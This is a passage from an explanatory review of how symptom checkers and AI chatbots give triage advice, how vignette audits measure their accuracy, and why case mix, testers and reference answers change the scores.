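# What audits of symptom checkers reveal about how people act on AI health advice

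## Symptom checkers, triage and the steps from advice to action

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks a person structured questions about their symptoms and returns a list of possible causes, advice on where and how soon to seek care, or both. People use one before speaking to a doctor or nurse, often to decide whether they need to. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), the first systematic test of these tools, ran 45 written cases through 23 of them. AI chatbots, which run on large language models, now do much the same job for far more people. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

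Advice on where and how soon to seek care is a form of triage, from the French *trier*, to sort. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, trace the practice from wartime medicine to emergency departments and then to telephone lines, where nurses work through written protocols with the caller. Software later automated those protocols, which made the service quicker and more private but removed the nurse, who could notice a muddled answer and ask again.

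### How a symptom checker reaches its advice

Most tools open with age, sex and the main complaint. What happens next depends on whether the tool follows rules or calculates probabilities.

NHS 111 online is the rule-based digital triage service of England's National Health Service. The NHS says the user picks one of about 120 topics, one symptom at a time, and answers questions until the service reaches an outcome such as an emergency department, a callback from a nurse, a pharmacist or self-care. It gives no diagnosis. The telephone service uses the same system, which asks about threats to life first, according to NHS Pathways' *How it works*. A long interview is therefore a mildly good sign, because the user has got past the questions about threats to life. Rule-based tools can triage without diagnosing. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* describes a Canadian tool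 whose designers compiled a decision tree of 247 questions and computational steps and removed any diagnostic question whose answer could not change the triage advice.

Other tools estimate how likely each condition is and revise the estimates after every answer. In an example with an invented patient and invented figures, Marta, who is 46, has an ache in her left calf two days after a nine-hour flight. The tool considers only two causes, a muscle strain and a blood clot in a deep vein, and starts by assuming that 90 of every 100 people with her complaint have a strain and 10 have a clot. It first asks whether the calf is swollen. 70% of people with a clot would say yes, as would 20% of people with a strain, so a yes leaves 7 clots and 18 strains and raises the probability of a clot from 10% to 28%. It then asks about recent long journeys, which 40% of the clot patients and 10% of the strain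 patients have made. A second yes leaves 2.8 clots and 1.8 strains, which raises the probability of a clot to 61%, while a no leaves 4.2 clots and 16.2 strains, which lowers it to 21%. This calculation assumes that swelling and recent travel are unrelated among people with the same cause. So if Marta forgets the flight, or doesn't think it counts as a "journey", the tool puts a strain at the top of her list instead of a clot.

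Real engines do this on a much larger scale. The one behind Symptomate, a free public tool from Infermedica, covers more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms. It asks whichever question would be most informative at that point in the interview. The algorithm in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* instead always asks about the symptom it currently rates most likely. It then raises or lowers its ratings of the linked diseases according to the answer, and changes nothing if the user is unsure.

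Ada, a widely used app, then shows the user one to five "condition suggestions" and a recommended level of urgency, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. Tools often express the ranking as a frequency; *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* gives the example of telling users that 7 out of 10 people with their symptoms had a given condition. The most likely condition may not be the most urgent. A strain heads Marta's list, but a 21% chance of a clot is a good reason to see a doctor today.

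### How an AI chatbot differs

Marta can tell a chatbot, without being asked, that her calf hurts badly, that she flew home on Saturday and that she suspects the gym caused it. The language model bases its reply on the whole exchange so far. It has no fixed order of questions and no explicit table of conditions to update, so it may not ask about swelling. Developers try to train models to ask such questions. OpenAI, for example, describes work on getting its models to ask for missing context and to recognise when someone may need urgent care, but a trained tendency is less reliable than a rule that applies every time.

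Marta can also continue the conversation by adding a detail, correcting a misunderstanding, or pushing back on advice she dislikes, and if she allows it, ChatGPT can draw on her connected medical records. The fourth reply may differ from the first, which makes it harder to say what "the advice" was. Two people who type identical words may also get different replies. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, list this problem among the open questions for anyone who tests these systems.

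Users can't always tell the two kinds of tool apart. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), a study from Infermedica itself, describes a chatbot version of Symptomate. A language model reads the free text and handles the dialogue, while the symptom checker's older probability engine chooses the questions and sets the level of care.

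Symptom checkers and AI chatbots both come with disclaimers. All eight symptom checkers in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* had terms of use stating that they do not provide medical diagnosis, advice or treatment, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Despite these disclaimers, people with a symptom such as a sore calf will presumably still ask these tools what is causing it and what to do about it.

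### Triage levels and the two kinds of error

A triage level is the recommended urgency and place of care. Semigran and colleagues used three levels: emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Symptomate has five: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency room and an ambulance. Self-triage is when a layperson makes the same judgement, with or without a tool.

Under-triage means advising or choosing less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising or choosing more. In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) write that under-triage risks the patient's own health, and they link over-triage to overused services and crowded emergency departments. The designers at NHS Pathways had to weigh both risks when they wrote questions for people monitoring their blood oxygen at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. A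 reading of 92% or less meant an emergency ambulance. For readings of 93 or 94%, they needed further questions, because sending too many ambulances would take them from other callers in need, and sending too few would harm some people with low oxygen.

Over-triage also burdens patients, who may lose a day's work, pay a bill and spend a night worrying. But these burdens are spread across many people and are hard to trace. A missed clot can lead to a complaint that names the tool, while an unnecessary visit goes unnoticed among all the others. That alone probably makes developers lean towards caution.

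To judge whether advice is correct, researchers usually start from a vignette, a description of a patient that serves as a test case, and ask clinicians to set the reference answer, which is the diagnosis or triage level that will count as correct. For triage, this answer is a matter of judgement. Naved and Luo point out that clinicians would send the same patient to different places, and that several of those places might resolve the problem. Many doctors would want Marta, for example, to be seen the same day in a clinic, while others would send her to an emergency department because the ultrasound machine is there. On the three-level scale that Kopka and Feufel recommend, a same-day appointment counts as non-emergency care. If that is the reference answer, a tool that sends her to the emergency department has over-triaged her, although few clinicians would object.

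Two more terms describe the user. A care intention is what someone says they plan to do about their symptoms. Adherence is whether the care they actually sought matches the advice they received. Published studies sometimes confuse the two. For example, Marecka and colleagues report "self-reported intended adherence", which is a care intention, because the survey came straight after the advice and nobody checked where users went for care. High adherence also doesn't prove that users benefit, since Marta would do better to ignore a tool that wrongly tells her to rest her leg.

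### From a symptom to an outcome

Long before chatbots, health psychologists divided the time between a first symptom and treatment into stages. *The Andersen Model of Total Patient Delay* (Walter, Webster and colleagues, 2012) reviews the best-known scheme, which has five intervals. The first four are the time a person takes to judge that a symptom means illness, to decide that the illness needs a doctor, to act on that decision, and to get to the appointment. The fifth is the time the health service then takes to begin treatment. A later scheme, the Model of Pathways to Treatment, combines the first two into a single appraisal interval. As *I never thought to bring them up to the doctor* summarises the model, people search online and talk to friends during this interval, and those who meet obstacles such as a lack of insurance may return from seeking help to reappraising the symptom.

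These schemes describe delay in general. To trace what happens to a piece of advice, we need to divide the appraisal stage into smaller steps: the person notices and describes the symptom, the tool gives advice, and the person understands the advice, decides what to do and acts. The illness then takes its course. Marta's case can go wrong at any one of these steps even if the others go well.

She may leave out a symptom. She has been a little breathless on the stairs, which could mean that part of a clot has reached her lungs, but she puts it down to being unfit and reports only the symptoms in her calf. The tool correctly processes what she entered, but its advice would suit a patient who isn't breathless.

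Or she reports everything, and the tool's advice is to rest and apply ice. Most people have this failure in mind when they ask whether such tools are safe.

Suppose instead that the tool correctly advises a medical assessment within 24 hours, but the same screen lists muscle strain among the possible causes. Marta mistakes this familiar name for the diagnosis and dismisses the 24-hour advice as something every app adds, so she closes the page reassured.

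She may also understand the advice and decide against following it, perhaps because a colleague had the same pain last year and it was nothing, because she has a deadline, or because she remembers what the last visit cost.

If Marta does decide to see her GP, her surgery has no appointment until Thursday. NHS 111 online can tell a user to contact their own GP, but it cannot book the appointment. Anyone who asked Marta on Monday evening would have recorded that she intended to see a doctor the next day, but on Tuesday she is at work instead.

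Even when every step goes well, the outcome can be bad because the clot moves before the scan or the doctor misses it. Good outcomes despite failed steps are more common, since most sore calves are harmless and a person who got poor advice and ignored it will usually recover. One patient's recovery is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

A good tool is not enough, because it doesn't ensure that every step from description to action goes right. If each of the five steps went right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would go right only 59% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and errors can cancel. For example, a tool wrongly reassures Marta, but she goes to the hospital anyway because she is still frightened. So nobody can work out the result of the whole sequence from the quality of one step.

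### Which steps each kind of study observes

| Kind of study | Person describes | Tool advises | Person understands | Person decides | Person acts | Illness runs its course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with written cases | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Study with patients | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes | rarely | rarely |
| Randomised experiment | sometimes | yes | yes | usually as an intention | rarely | rarely |
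| Records and surveys of users | as entered | yes | rarely | often as an intention | sometimes | sometimes |

In an audit with written cases, a researcher types the vignette into the tool and compares the result with the reference answer. No patient takes part. Kopka and Feufel call what this measures "technical accuracy", but they note that the person entering the case still affects the result. When the tool asks a question the vignette does not answer, clinicians use their medical judgement, while laypeople guess or skip it.

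In studies with patients, people describe their own symptoms. Meer, who works for the company behind a Swiss symptom checker, tested its safety with 2,543 patients at a single centre, and other researchers have tested Ada with people in an emergency department. Patients in such settings have already decided to seek care and done so, so the advice comes too late to affect that decision. *SymptomAI* (2026) used a conversational agent to interview people about their own symptoms and compared its suggestions with the diagnoses that participants reported receiving from a healthcare provider. This comparison links the description and the advice to a later diagnosis, but it does not show whether the advice changed what anyone did.

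Randomised experiments are the natural way to study how people understand advice and decide what to do, because chance alone determines who gets which advice. Most use invented cases, so participants say what they would do about an illness they do not have. Some also show everyone a ready-made result, so participants never describe any symptoms. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* that researchers should nonetheless study tools together with the people who use them.

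A tool's logs typically end with its advice or a question about what the user plans to do. To find out what people did next, researchers need appointment or hospital records, or follow-up surveys. They then know where a person went, but often not where that person should have gone, because no clinician examined them at the time to set a reference answer.

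## Audits of symptom checkers with written cases

Most of what researchers know about the quality of symptom checkers comes from audits with written cases. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the studies behind the published systematic reviews in *Symptom checkers* and found that two thirds used written cases (vignettes). These audits are quick and cheap, and they test every tool on the same cases, which is hard to arrange with real patients.

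### How researchers run an audit

The audits start by choosing which tools to test. Semigran and colleagues looked for free, public symptom checkers in English that covered a range of conditions. Schmieding's 2022 repeat of that audit, *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, also excluded apps with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a user rating below four stars. This brings the sample closer to what people use and probably removes some of the worst tools.

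The 45 vignettes in the 2015 audit came from textbooks and other medical sources, so each had a known diagnosis. Fifteen were emergencies, such as a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 15 were non-emergencies, such as a middle-ear infection, and 15 were self-care cases, such as a viral cold.

A textbook case comes with a diagnosis, but somebody still has to decide on the right level of care. Kopka and Feufel write that in 2015 two physicians rated each case separately and then discussed their disagreements, although an earlier review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), had found no information on how the levels were chosen. The 2015 audit treated a clot in a deep leg vein as an emergency. An Australian team that reused many of the vignettes in 2020 lowered it to "urgent" because treatment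 with anticoagulant tablets had improved. Advice that a patient like Marta see a doctor within the day would therefore be wrong in the first audit and right in the second.

In most audits, one person then enters all the cases into each tool. For the 2022 repeat, this was a research assistant with no clinical training. Two physicians had first added details that the tools were likely to ask for, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was. Some cases can't be entered into some tools. For example, a tool made for children won't accept a 60-year-old. Schmieding's 22 tools could have produced 990 triage results but produced 796. The missing results don't count against a tool, so a narrow scope doesn't lower its score.

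Before researchers can score a symptom checker, they have to fit its wording into their triage levels, and some tools give more than one answer. WebMD, for example, attaches triage advice to each condition on its list. Semigran and colleagues counted the most urgent advice on the list, while Schmieding counted the advice for the condition at the top. Semigran's rule makes the same tool look more cautious than Schmieding's does.

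### The 2015 audit

Some of the 23 tools offered only diagnosis or only triage, so Semigran and colleagues scored 770 diagnostic results and 532 triage results. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases and in their top 20 in 58%. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) report in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* that individual tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 5% to 50% of cases.

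The triage advice was correct in 57% of cases: 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases, and 33% of self-care cases. Individual tools ranged from 33% (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%) to 78% (64% to 91%). The intervals are wide because each tool answered at most 45 cases, but they don't overlap, so the best and worst tools did differ. The audit was too small to rank the tools in between.

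Semigran and colleagues interpreted the pattern across the three groups as "risk averse" advice. On a three-level scale, any error on an emergency case advises too little care, and any error on a self-care case advises too much. Accuracy was high for emergencies and low for self-care cases, so most errors advised too much care. Schmieding later counted the errors in the 2015 data for the 11 tools that could recommend self-care, and found 110 over-triage errors and 39 under-triage errors.

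Some of this caution was built into the tools. According to Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, four of the 23 tools advised professional help in every case, so they got every self-care case wrong. Among the 11 tools that could recommend self-care, accuracy on those cases was 46%, compared with 33% for the whole sample. One tool, iTriage, always advised emergency care. Because a third of the cases were emergencies, this approach would be correct for every emergency but only 33% of cases overall, the same as the lowest score in the audit.

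Cautious tools can still give unsafe advice. An accuracy of 80% on emergencies means that the advice was not urgent enough in one emergency out of five. The tools that could recommend self-care usually made this error by advising an ordinary appointment, but in about 4% of emergencies they advised staying at home.

Cautious tools also send many people to a doctor unnecessarily. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues illustrate this using studies in which tools recommended a medical consultation in about 85% of episodes. If 20 of every 100 users need professional care and the tool correctly refers 18 of them, the other 67 referrals go to people who could have looked after themselves. Only 13 of the 80 people who don't need professional care are told so. Someone who uses an app to find out whether to see a doctor will therefore usually be told to go, whether or not they need to.

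The reception in 2015 was less negative than one would expect from these numbers. Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) reported that the tools were roughly as accurate as the telephone triage lines that doctors' practices use, and better than a general internet search. In *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, the editorial that accompanied the audit, Wyatt (2015) could imagine doctors suggesting the tools to patients on a plane or an oil rig, but added that few doctors would want politicians to see the tools as a cheaper replacement for out-of-hours care.

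### The same cases in front of doctors

The tools' score of 34% is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the cases are. In 2016 the same research group gave the 45 vignettes to physicians and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. In all, 234 physicians took part, with at least 20 on each case. They listed the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tools, and included it in their top three 84% of the time, compared with 51%, according to Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine*. The gap was widest for severe and uncommon conditions.

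The physicians had no examination findings or blood tests to help them, and about half were still in training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps*. But they had the advantage of reading the whole vignette, while a symptom checker receives only the parts that can be entered through its menus and questions.

The comparison covered only diagnosis, not whether the physicians would have sent the patients to the right place. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025), a later and smaller audit, did examine this, comparing four tools with four British GPs on 51 vignettes. One of the tools was Healthily, and one author worked for the company that makes it. The GPs recognised 86% of the emergencies and the tools 77%, but only 14 of the vignettes were emergencies, so the difference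 could be due to chance. The other 37 cases belonged in primary care. The GPs placed 92% of these correctly and the tools 83%, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

Sutaria and colleagues also listed the "red flags" for each primary care case, the extra symptoms a doctor would ask about to rule out something serious. The GPs' questions covered 72% of the red flags, and the tools' questions covered 37%. Ada recognised 93% of the emergencies but covered only 27% of the red flags, while Babylon covered 43% of the red flags but recognised only 52% of the emergencies. Tools that covered more red flags did not recognise more emergencies, perhaps because written emergency cases usually state the alarming symptom outright.

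### Later audits and the question of improvement

The Australian audit of 2020 tested 36 tools on 48 vignettes. According to Wallace and colleagues, the tools on average listed the correct diagnosis first in 36% of cases and gave correct triage advice in 49%, with individual tools ranging from 17% to 61% on triage. The triage average is lower than in the 2015 audit by Semigran and colleagues, but the Australian audit used four triage levels instead of three, which left more ways to be wrong. Triage accuracy was again highest for emergencies, at 63%, compared with 56% for urgent cases, 30% for non-urgent cases and 40% for self-care. Caution could not explain some of the errors, such as one tool's recommendation of non-urgent care for a stroke. The tools listed the right diagnosis first for 42% of the common conditions but only 4% of the uncommon ones, so a few more rare diseases in the set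 would have lowered the diagnostic average considerably.

In Britain, Ceney and colleagues tested 10 symptom checkers on 50 vignettes. According to Kopka and colleagues, the study also used four triage levels and took its reference answers from the 2015 audit, after checking them against summaries of national clinical guidance. The best tool, Doctorlink, gave correct triage advice in 90% of cases. Ceney and colleagues also examined how the advice might affect demand for health services. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how many users would follow the advice, because tests with written cases don't measure this.

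Neither audit can show whether symptom checkers had improved, because each changed the cases or the scale. Schmieding's audit kept both the same. The team searched for tools in early 2020 and later that year ran the original 45 vignettes through 22 of them, using the original reference answers. The median tool gave correct triage advice in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

But the kinds of error had changed. The table shows what the tools advised for each group of cases. It includes only tools that could recommend self-care, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

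| Correct level for the case | Year | Advised emergency care | Advised non-emergency care | Advised self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2015 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Emergency | 2020 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| Non-emergency | 2015 | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| Non-emergency | 2020 | 13% | 72% | 16% |
| Self-care | 2015 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Self-care | 2020 | 3% | 51% | 46% |

These tools advised emergency care in 43% of results in 2015 and 25% in 2020, on a set where a third of the cases were emergencies. In 2020 they raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more real emergencies, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the overall accuracy score, which therefore shows neither. The tools seem to have raised their threshold for sending people to hospital without getting much better at identifying who needs to go. Over-triage errors still outnumbered under-triage errors in 2020, but only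 by 131 to 118, so most of the caution seen in 2015 had gone.

The reason for the drop in recognised emergencies is less clear. Only 8 of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available, and 5 of those 8 had improved their overall score, so the drop may come more from new tools entering the sample than from old ones getting worse. The different rule for tools with several pieces of advice could have contributed a little, but it affected only three apps. The drop is probably not due to how one research assistant entered the cases, because Schmieding found much the same thing in the Australian data, where the median tool recognised 62% of emergencies.

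Diagnosis did seem to improve, with the median tool putting the right condition first in 46% of cases in 2020, up from 36%. But the vignettes had been public for five years by then, so developers could have tuned their products on them. In the Australian audit, where more than a third of the vignettes were new, the median was 34%. The lower figure would fit with some developers having done such tuning, though the two audits also covered different tools.

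Even when a tool listed the correct diagnosis first, its triage advice was wrong 38% of the time in both 2015 and 2020. Nine in ten of those errors were over-triage in 2015, but only about half were in 2020. Some of the errors could reflect differences between countries in where patients with a given illness go for care. Schmieding doubts that this explains the errors about emergencies, since health systems differ less on what counts as one.

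The team also had answers from 91 laypeople who had triaged the same 45 cases without help. Four of the 22 tools did better than the median layperson in every respect at judging whether a case was an emergency, and five did so at judging whether it needed medical care at all, but no tool did both. A person who already judges as well as the app may gain nothing from it, unless the two make different mistakes.

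The highest scores need especially close scrutiny. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) tested a Swedish tool made by Platform24, which employs several of them. They sensibly built 69 vignettes from real cases that telephone triage had got wrong and healthcare providers had reported to the national inspectorate. Seven physicians entered every case, and after exclusions the tool's advice was correct in 91% of 390 runs.

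Of the 64 vignettes in the final analysis, 46 called for immediate assessment and none for self-care, so a tool that leaned heavily towards caution would have done well. The reference answers came from the Swedish national triage guidelines, and the tool's own rules are based on the same guidelines. The audit therefore largely tested whether the software applied the guidelines correctly, not whether the guidelines are right. Of the 25 under-triage errors, 14 came from a single deliberate departure from the guidelines. The developers had lowered the urgency for children who are very thirsty or urinate a lot but have no other warning signs.

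### A spread from 11.5% to 90%

By 2025 there were enough of these studies for Kopka and colleagues to compare symptom checkers, language models and laypeople in a systematic review. It included 19 studies of self-triage, 14 of them on symptom checkers, 4 on language models and 4 on laypeople, with some covering more than one group. The share of cases triaged correctly ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, and from 47.3% to 62.4% for unaided laypeople.

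These ranges are not quite comparable, because the figures for symptom checkers are scores of single tools, while those for laypeople are averages over groups of participants, which hide the best and worst individuals. No study reported individual laypeople's scores. Study averages for symptom checkers run from 25.9% to 88.0%, which is still a far wider range than for laypeople.

The review also breaks accuracy down by urgency. Each figure in the table is an average over the studies that reported it, with the range in brackets.

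| Cases | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75% (57–100%) | 67% (50–87%) | 68% (58–79%) |
| Non-emergency | 70% (55–83%) | 94% (87–100%) | 71% (68–73%) |
| Self-care | 42% (0–74%) | 11% (6–17%) | 36% (25–47%) |

The language models in these studies were mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, several generations behind what people use now, and audits of newer systems such as ChatGPT Health have since appeared. The older models told nearly everyone to see a doctor, which explains both the 94% and the 11%. Their overall accuracy was respectable, but it depended on how many of the cases needed a doctor. Laypeople recognised emergencies about as well as the software did. They had the most trouble deciding whether they needed care at all, and only some symptom checkers would have helped them with that decision.

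Part of the range from 11.5% to 90% reflects real differences between symptom checkers. In the 2015 audit, scores ran from 33% to 78% even though every tool was tested on the same vignettes with the same scoring rule.

The rest of the variation has more to do with the studies. Symptomate scored 11.5% in one and 77.8% in another, so a single product covers most of the range, and software updates are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The 11.5% comes from a 2020 audit by Gilbert and colleagues, who used 200 vignettes and six triage levels. With six levels, a tool can be marked wrong for advising an appointment today when the reference answer is tomorrow. The 90% comes from Ceney and colleagues, and no other study in the review tested the tool that scored it.

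Reviewers report very different results for the same study. Kopka and colleagues give the average triage accuracy in the Gilbert audit as 25.9%, while Wallace and colleagues give it as 90.1%. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure includes only exact matches, while the higher one includes all advice that Gilbert and colleagues considered safe, which would include advice that was too cautious. Both figures could be accurate, but readers who saw only one would form very different views of the tools depending on which one they saw.

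Accuracy also varies with the kind of illness. Across eight studies listed by Wallace and colleagues, WebMD put the correct diagnosis first in 3% to 53% of cases, depending on the patients. The cautious pattern found in 2015 doesn't hold everywhere either. In a set of 42 eye problems, WebMD's advice was right for 88% of the non-urgent cases but only 39% of the emergencies.

There is also some doubt about which tools count as symptom checkers. Among the tools tested in more than one study, Healthy Children had the highest average in the review, 69%, just ahead of NHS 111 online at 66%. But Schmieding points out that Healthy Children doesn't assess anyone. It gives parents a page of advice to read for each complaint.

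A claim that "symptom checkers are about 57% accurate" is therefore almost meaningless unless it specifies the tools, the year, the cases and the scoring rule. Users can't decide from it whether to trust a particular app, because an average doesn't show how accurate any one app is. It also doesn't justify recommending symptom checkers in general or warning against them, and Kopka and colleagues decline to do either. Comparisons within one audit are much more reliable than comparisons between audits. A health service choosing between four tools can learn a good deal by running them all on the same cases, provided the cases resemble those of its patients.

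### What the audits can settle

Some findings have held up across different teams, countries and scales. Tools differ widely on identical cases. The typical tool lists the right diagnosis first less than half the time, and in most audits of general complaints it recommends the wrong level of care in a third to a half of cases. A correct diagnosis often comes with the wrong triage advice. Many tools miss a substantial share of textbook emergencies, which should be the easiest to recognise. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, writing in September 2026, see no sign that symptom checkers are becoming more accurate, although they consider the evidence weak. Kopka and colleagues rated 17 of their 19 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because the cases were invented and too clear-cut.

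These numbers don't measure what patients did, because no patients took part. The NHS's *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage audit study* summarises Wyatt's editorial, which warned that a tool's accuracy is little evidence of its effect on patients' health or their use of services. Ten years later, a review by Kopka and colleagues found no study that compared how well laypeople triage with a symptom checker and with a telephone line or a web search.

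## How well written cases stand in for patients

A symptom checker's score on written cases predicts how well it will advise users only if the cases resemble theirs, the tester answers the tool's questions as users would, and the reference answers are sound. Researchers have checked these conditions by giving the same cases to different testers and doctors, replacing textbook cases with patients' own words, and having people in waiting rooms use the tools.

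### Different testers and different doctors

El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) at Imperial College London examined the audit method itself in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, using the symptom checker Healthily. Healthily's maker funded the study but had no role in the design or analysis. The Royal College of General Practitioners wrote 139 vignettes. Six people without a medical background, two laypeople and four research assistants, each entered all of them, for a total of 834 runs. When a vignette didn't answer one of Healthily's questions, all six used standard assumptions, for example that the patient doesn't smoke, isn't pregnant and takes no medication.

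Even so, the testers often got different triage advice for the same vignette. El-Osta and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for triage advice was 0.48 across the six testers, and only 0.29 for urgent cases. *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, Stewart's article from Imperial's news service, reports El-Osta's explanation that testers who have to guess an answer can push the tool towards advice that suits what they typed but doesn't match the vignette.

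Patients don't have to guess in this way, but they make errors of their own. Schmieding points to evidence that laypeople vary a good deal in how they enter information into these apps, and suspects that audits overestimate accuracy because testers work from orderly text. A study with patients averages over many people, but an audit usually has only one or two testers. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, most of whom work for Healthily, point out in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (2024) that an audit's accuracy figure therefore measures the tester as well as the tool. Kopka and Feufel recommend using at least two testers, who enter only what the vignette states and answer "not sure" to everything else, and taking the advice that most of them receive as the tool's result.

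The doctors also disagreed about triage levels. The College's doctors wrote each story to fit a chosen condition and set the level by the most likely diagnosis. El-Osta and colleagues gave three independent GPs only the stories and asked them to set the level by the most serious diagnosis they considered possible. Marta's level would be based on the strain under the first rule and the clot under the second, even if every doctor agreed about what might be wrong with her leg.

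The College had put 32 of the 139 cases in urgent care. The three GPs, who all had the same stories and instructions, put 45, 38 and 83 there. Overall, the independent GPs and the College disagreed on triage in 26% of cases, according to Stewart.

El-Osta and colleagues then merged the two sets of answers. Across the research assistants' 556 runs, Healthily's triage accuracy rose from 43.3% to 61.9%, although the tool had not changed. Part of this rise looks like a counting problem. The published results list 127 runs as having no triage advice when scored against the College's answers, but only 14 when scored against the merged answers. Whether a tool gives advice can't depend on the reference answer. If we leave out the runs without advice, accuracy rises from 56% to 63%. This rise, which comes entirely from the reference answers, is still more than twice the change that Schmieding found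 in the median tool between 2015 and 2020.

The study's main safety figure is also misleading. El-Osta and colleagues report that 28.6% of the advice was unsafe, a figure repeated in Imperial's article. They added 4.3% of the primary care cases to 24.3% of the urgent cases, although these are percentages of different groups. Healthily advised too little care in 48 of the 556 runs, or 8.6%. Its under-triage of 24.3% of the urgent cases is more worrying.

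### How the case mix changes a score

A tool's overall accuracy is a weighted average. It depends on how often the tool is right at each level of urgency and on how many cases of each level the researchers include. For the 2015 audit, with its equal thirds of emergencies, non-emergency cases and self-care cases, the calculation is:

(80% + 55% + 33%) ÷ 3 = 56%

The published figure was 57%, because not every tool answered every case.

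People who use a symptom checker are unlikely to arrive in equal thirds. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% have an emergency, 45% have an ordinary medical problem and 50% have a complaint that will clear up by itself:

(0.05 × 80%) + (0.45 × 55%) + (0.50 × 33%) = 45%

The same tools lose 11 points. The table compares them with two imaginary tools that each give everyone the same advice. It also includes the tools that could recommend self-care, using Schmieding's data for 2015 and 2020.

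| Tool | Emergencies recognised | Overall accuracy, equal thirds | Overall accuracy, illustrative mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tool in the 2015 audit | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| Always says "see a doctor" | 0% | 33% | 45% |
| Always says "stay at home" | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Tools that could recommend self-care, 2015 | 79% | 61% | 53% |
| Tools that could recommend self-care, 2020 | 57% | 58% | 58% |

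On the illustrative mix of cases, a tool that tells everyone to see a doctor is as accurate overall as the average real tool, and one that tells everyone to stay at home is more accurate. Neither would be acceptable, because each would miss all 50 emergencies among every 1,000 users, while the average tool would miss 10. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary appointment as one error each, and rare emergencies hardly affect the score. A tool that went from recognising 80% of emergencies to recognising none would lose four percentage points of overall accuracy, and it could regain them by getting eight percentage points better at self-care cases.

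The mix of patients can even determine whether symptom checkers appear to have improved. With equal thirds, the tools that could recommend self-care got slightly worse between 2015 and 2020. With the illustrative mix, they got better, because emergencies, where they had lost accuracy, count for much less.

The mix also changes how likely a person who gets an emergency warning is to have an emergency. With equal thirds, about 60% of the emergency warnings from the 2015 tools would go to people with an emergency. With the illustrative mix, only about one in seven would. The tools are equally cautious in both calculations, but the second includes far more people without an emergency, so more of the warnings are false alarms.

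In the Imperial study, 87 of the 139 vignettes belonged in primary care under the merged answers, so a tool that always recommended primary care would have scored 62.6%, slightly more than Healthily's 61.9%. Healthily was still far more useful for urgent cases, since it recognised 76% of them.

The correct mix depends on who uses the tool and where they find it. In *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker*, Morse, Ostberg and colleagues (2020) studied routine use in a Californian health system. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that clinicians there considered 29% of the assessments highly urgent. That category is broader than emergencies, but the figure suggests that 5% could be too low for some services. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy separately for each urgency level, which lets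 readers apply their own mix.

### Cases in patients' own words

The calculation above assumes that a tool is equally accurate on textbook cases and on real complaints of the same urgency. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* by building vignettes from what people wrote while deciding whether to seek care.

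The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should draw their test cases from the situation they want to study. In real life, clues occur in particular combinations, which an invented case can break up. Chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old, so a researcher who changes only the patient's age also changes what the symptoms mean. Textbook cases are artificial in other ways. One of the 2015 vignettes includes findings from a clinician's examination of the patient's eye, which someone at home wouldn't have. Kopka and Feufel also doubt that people would consult a symptom checker about recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

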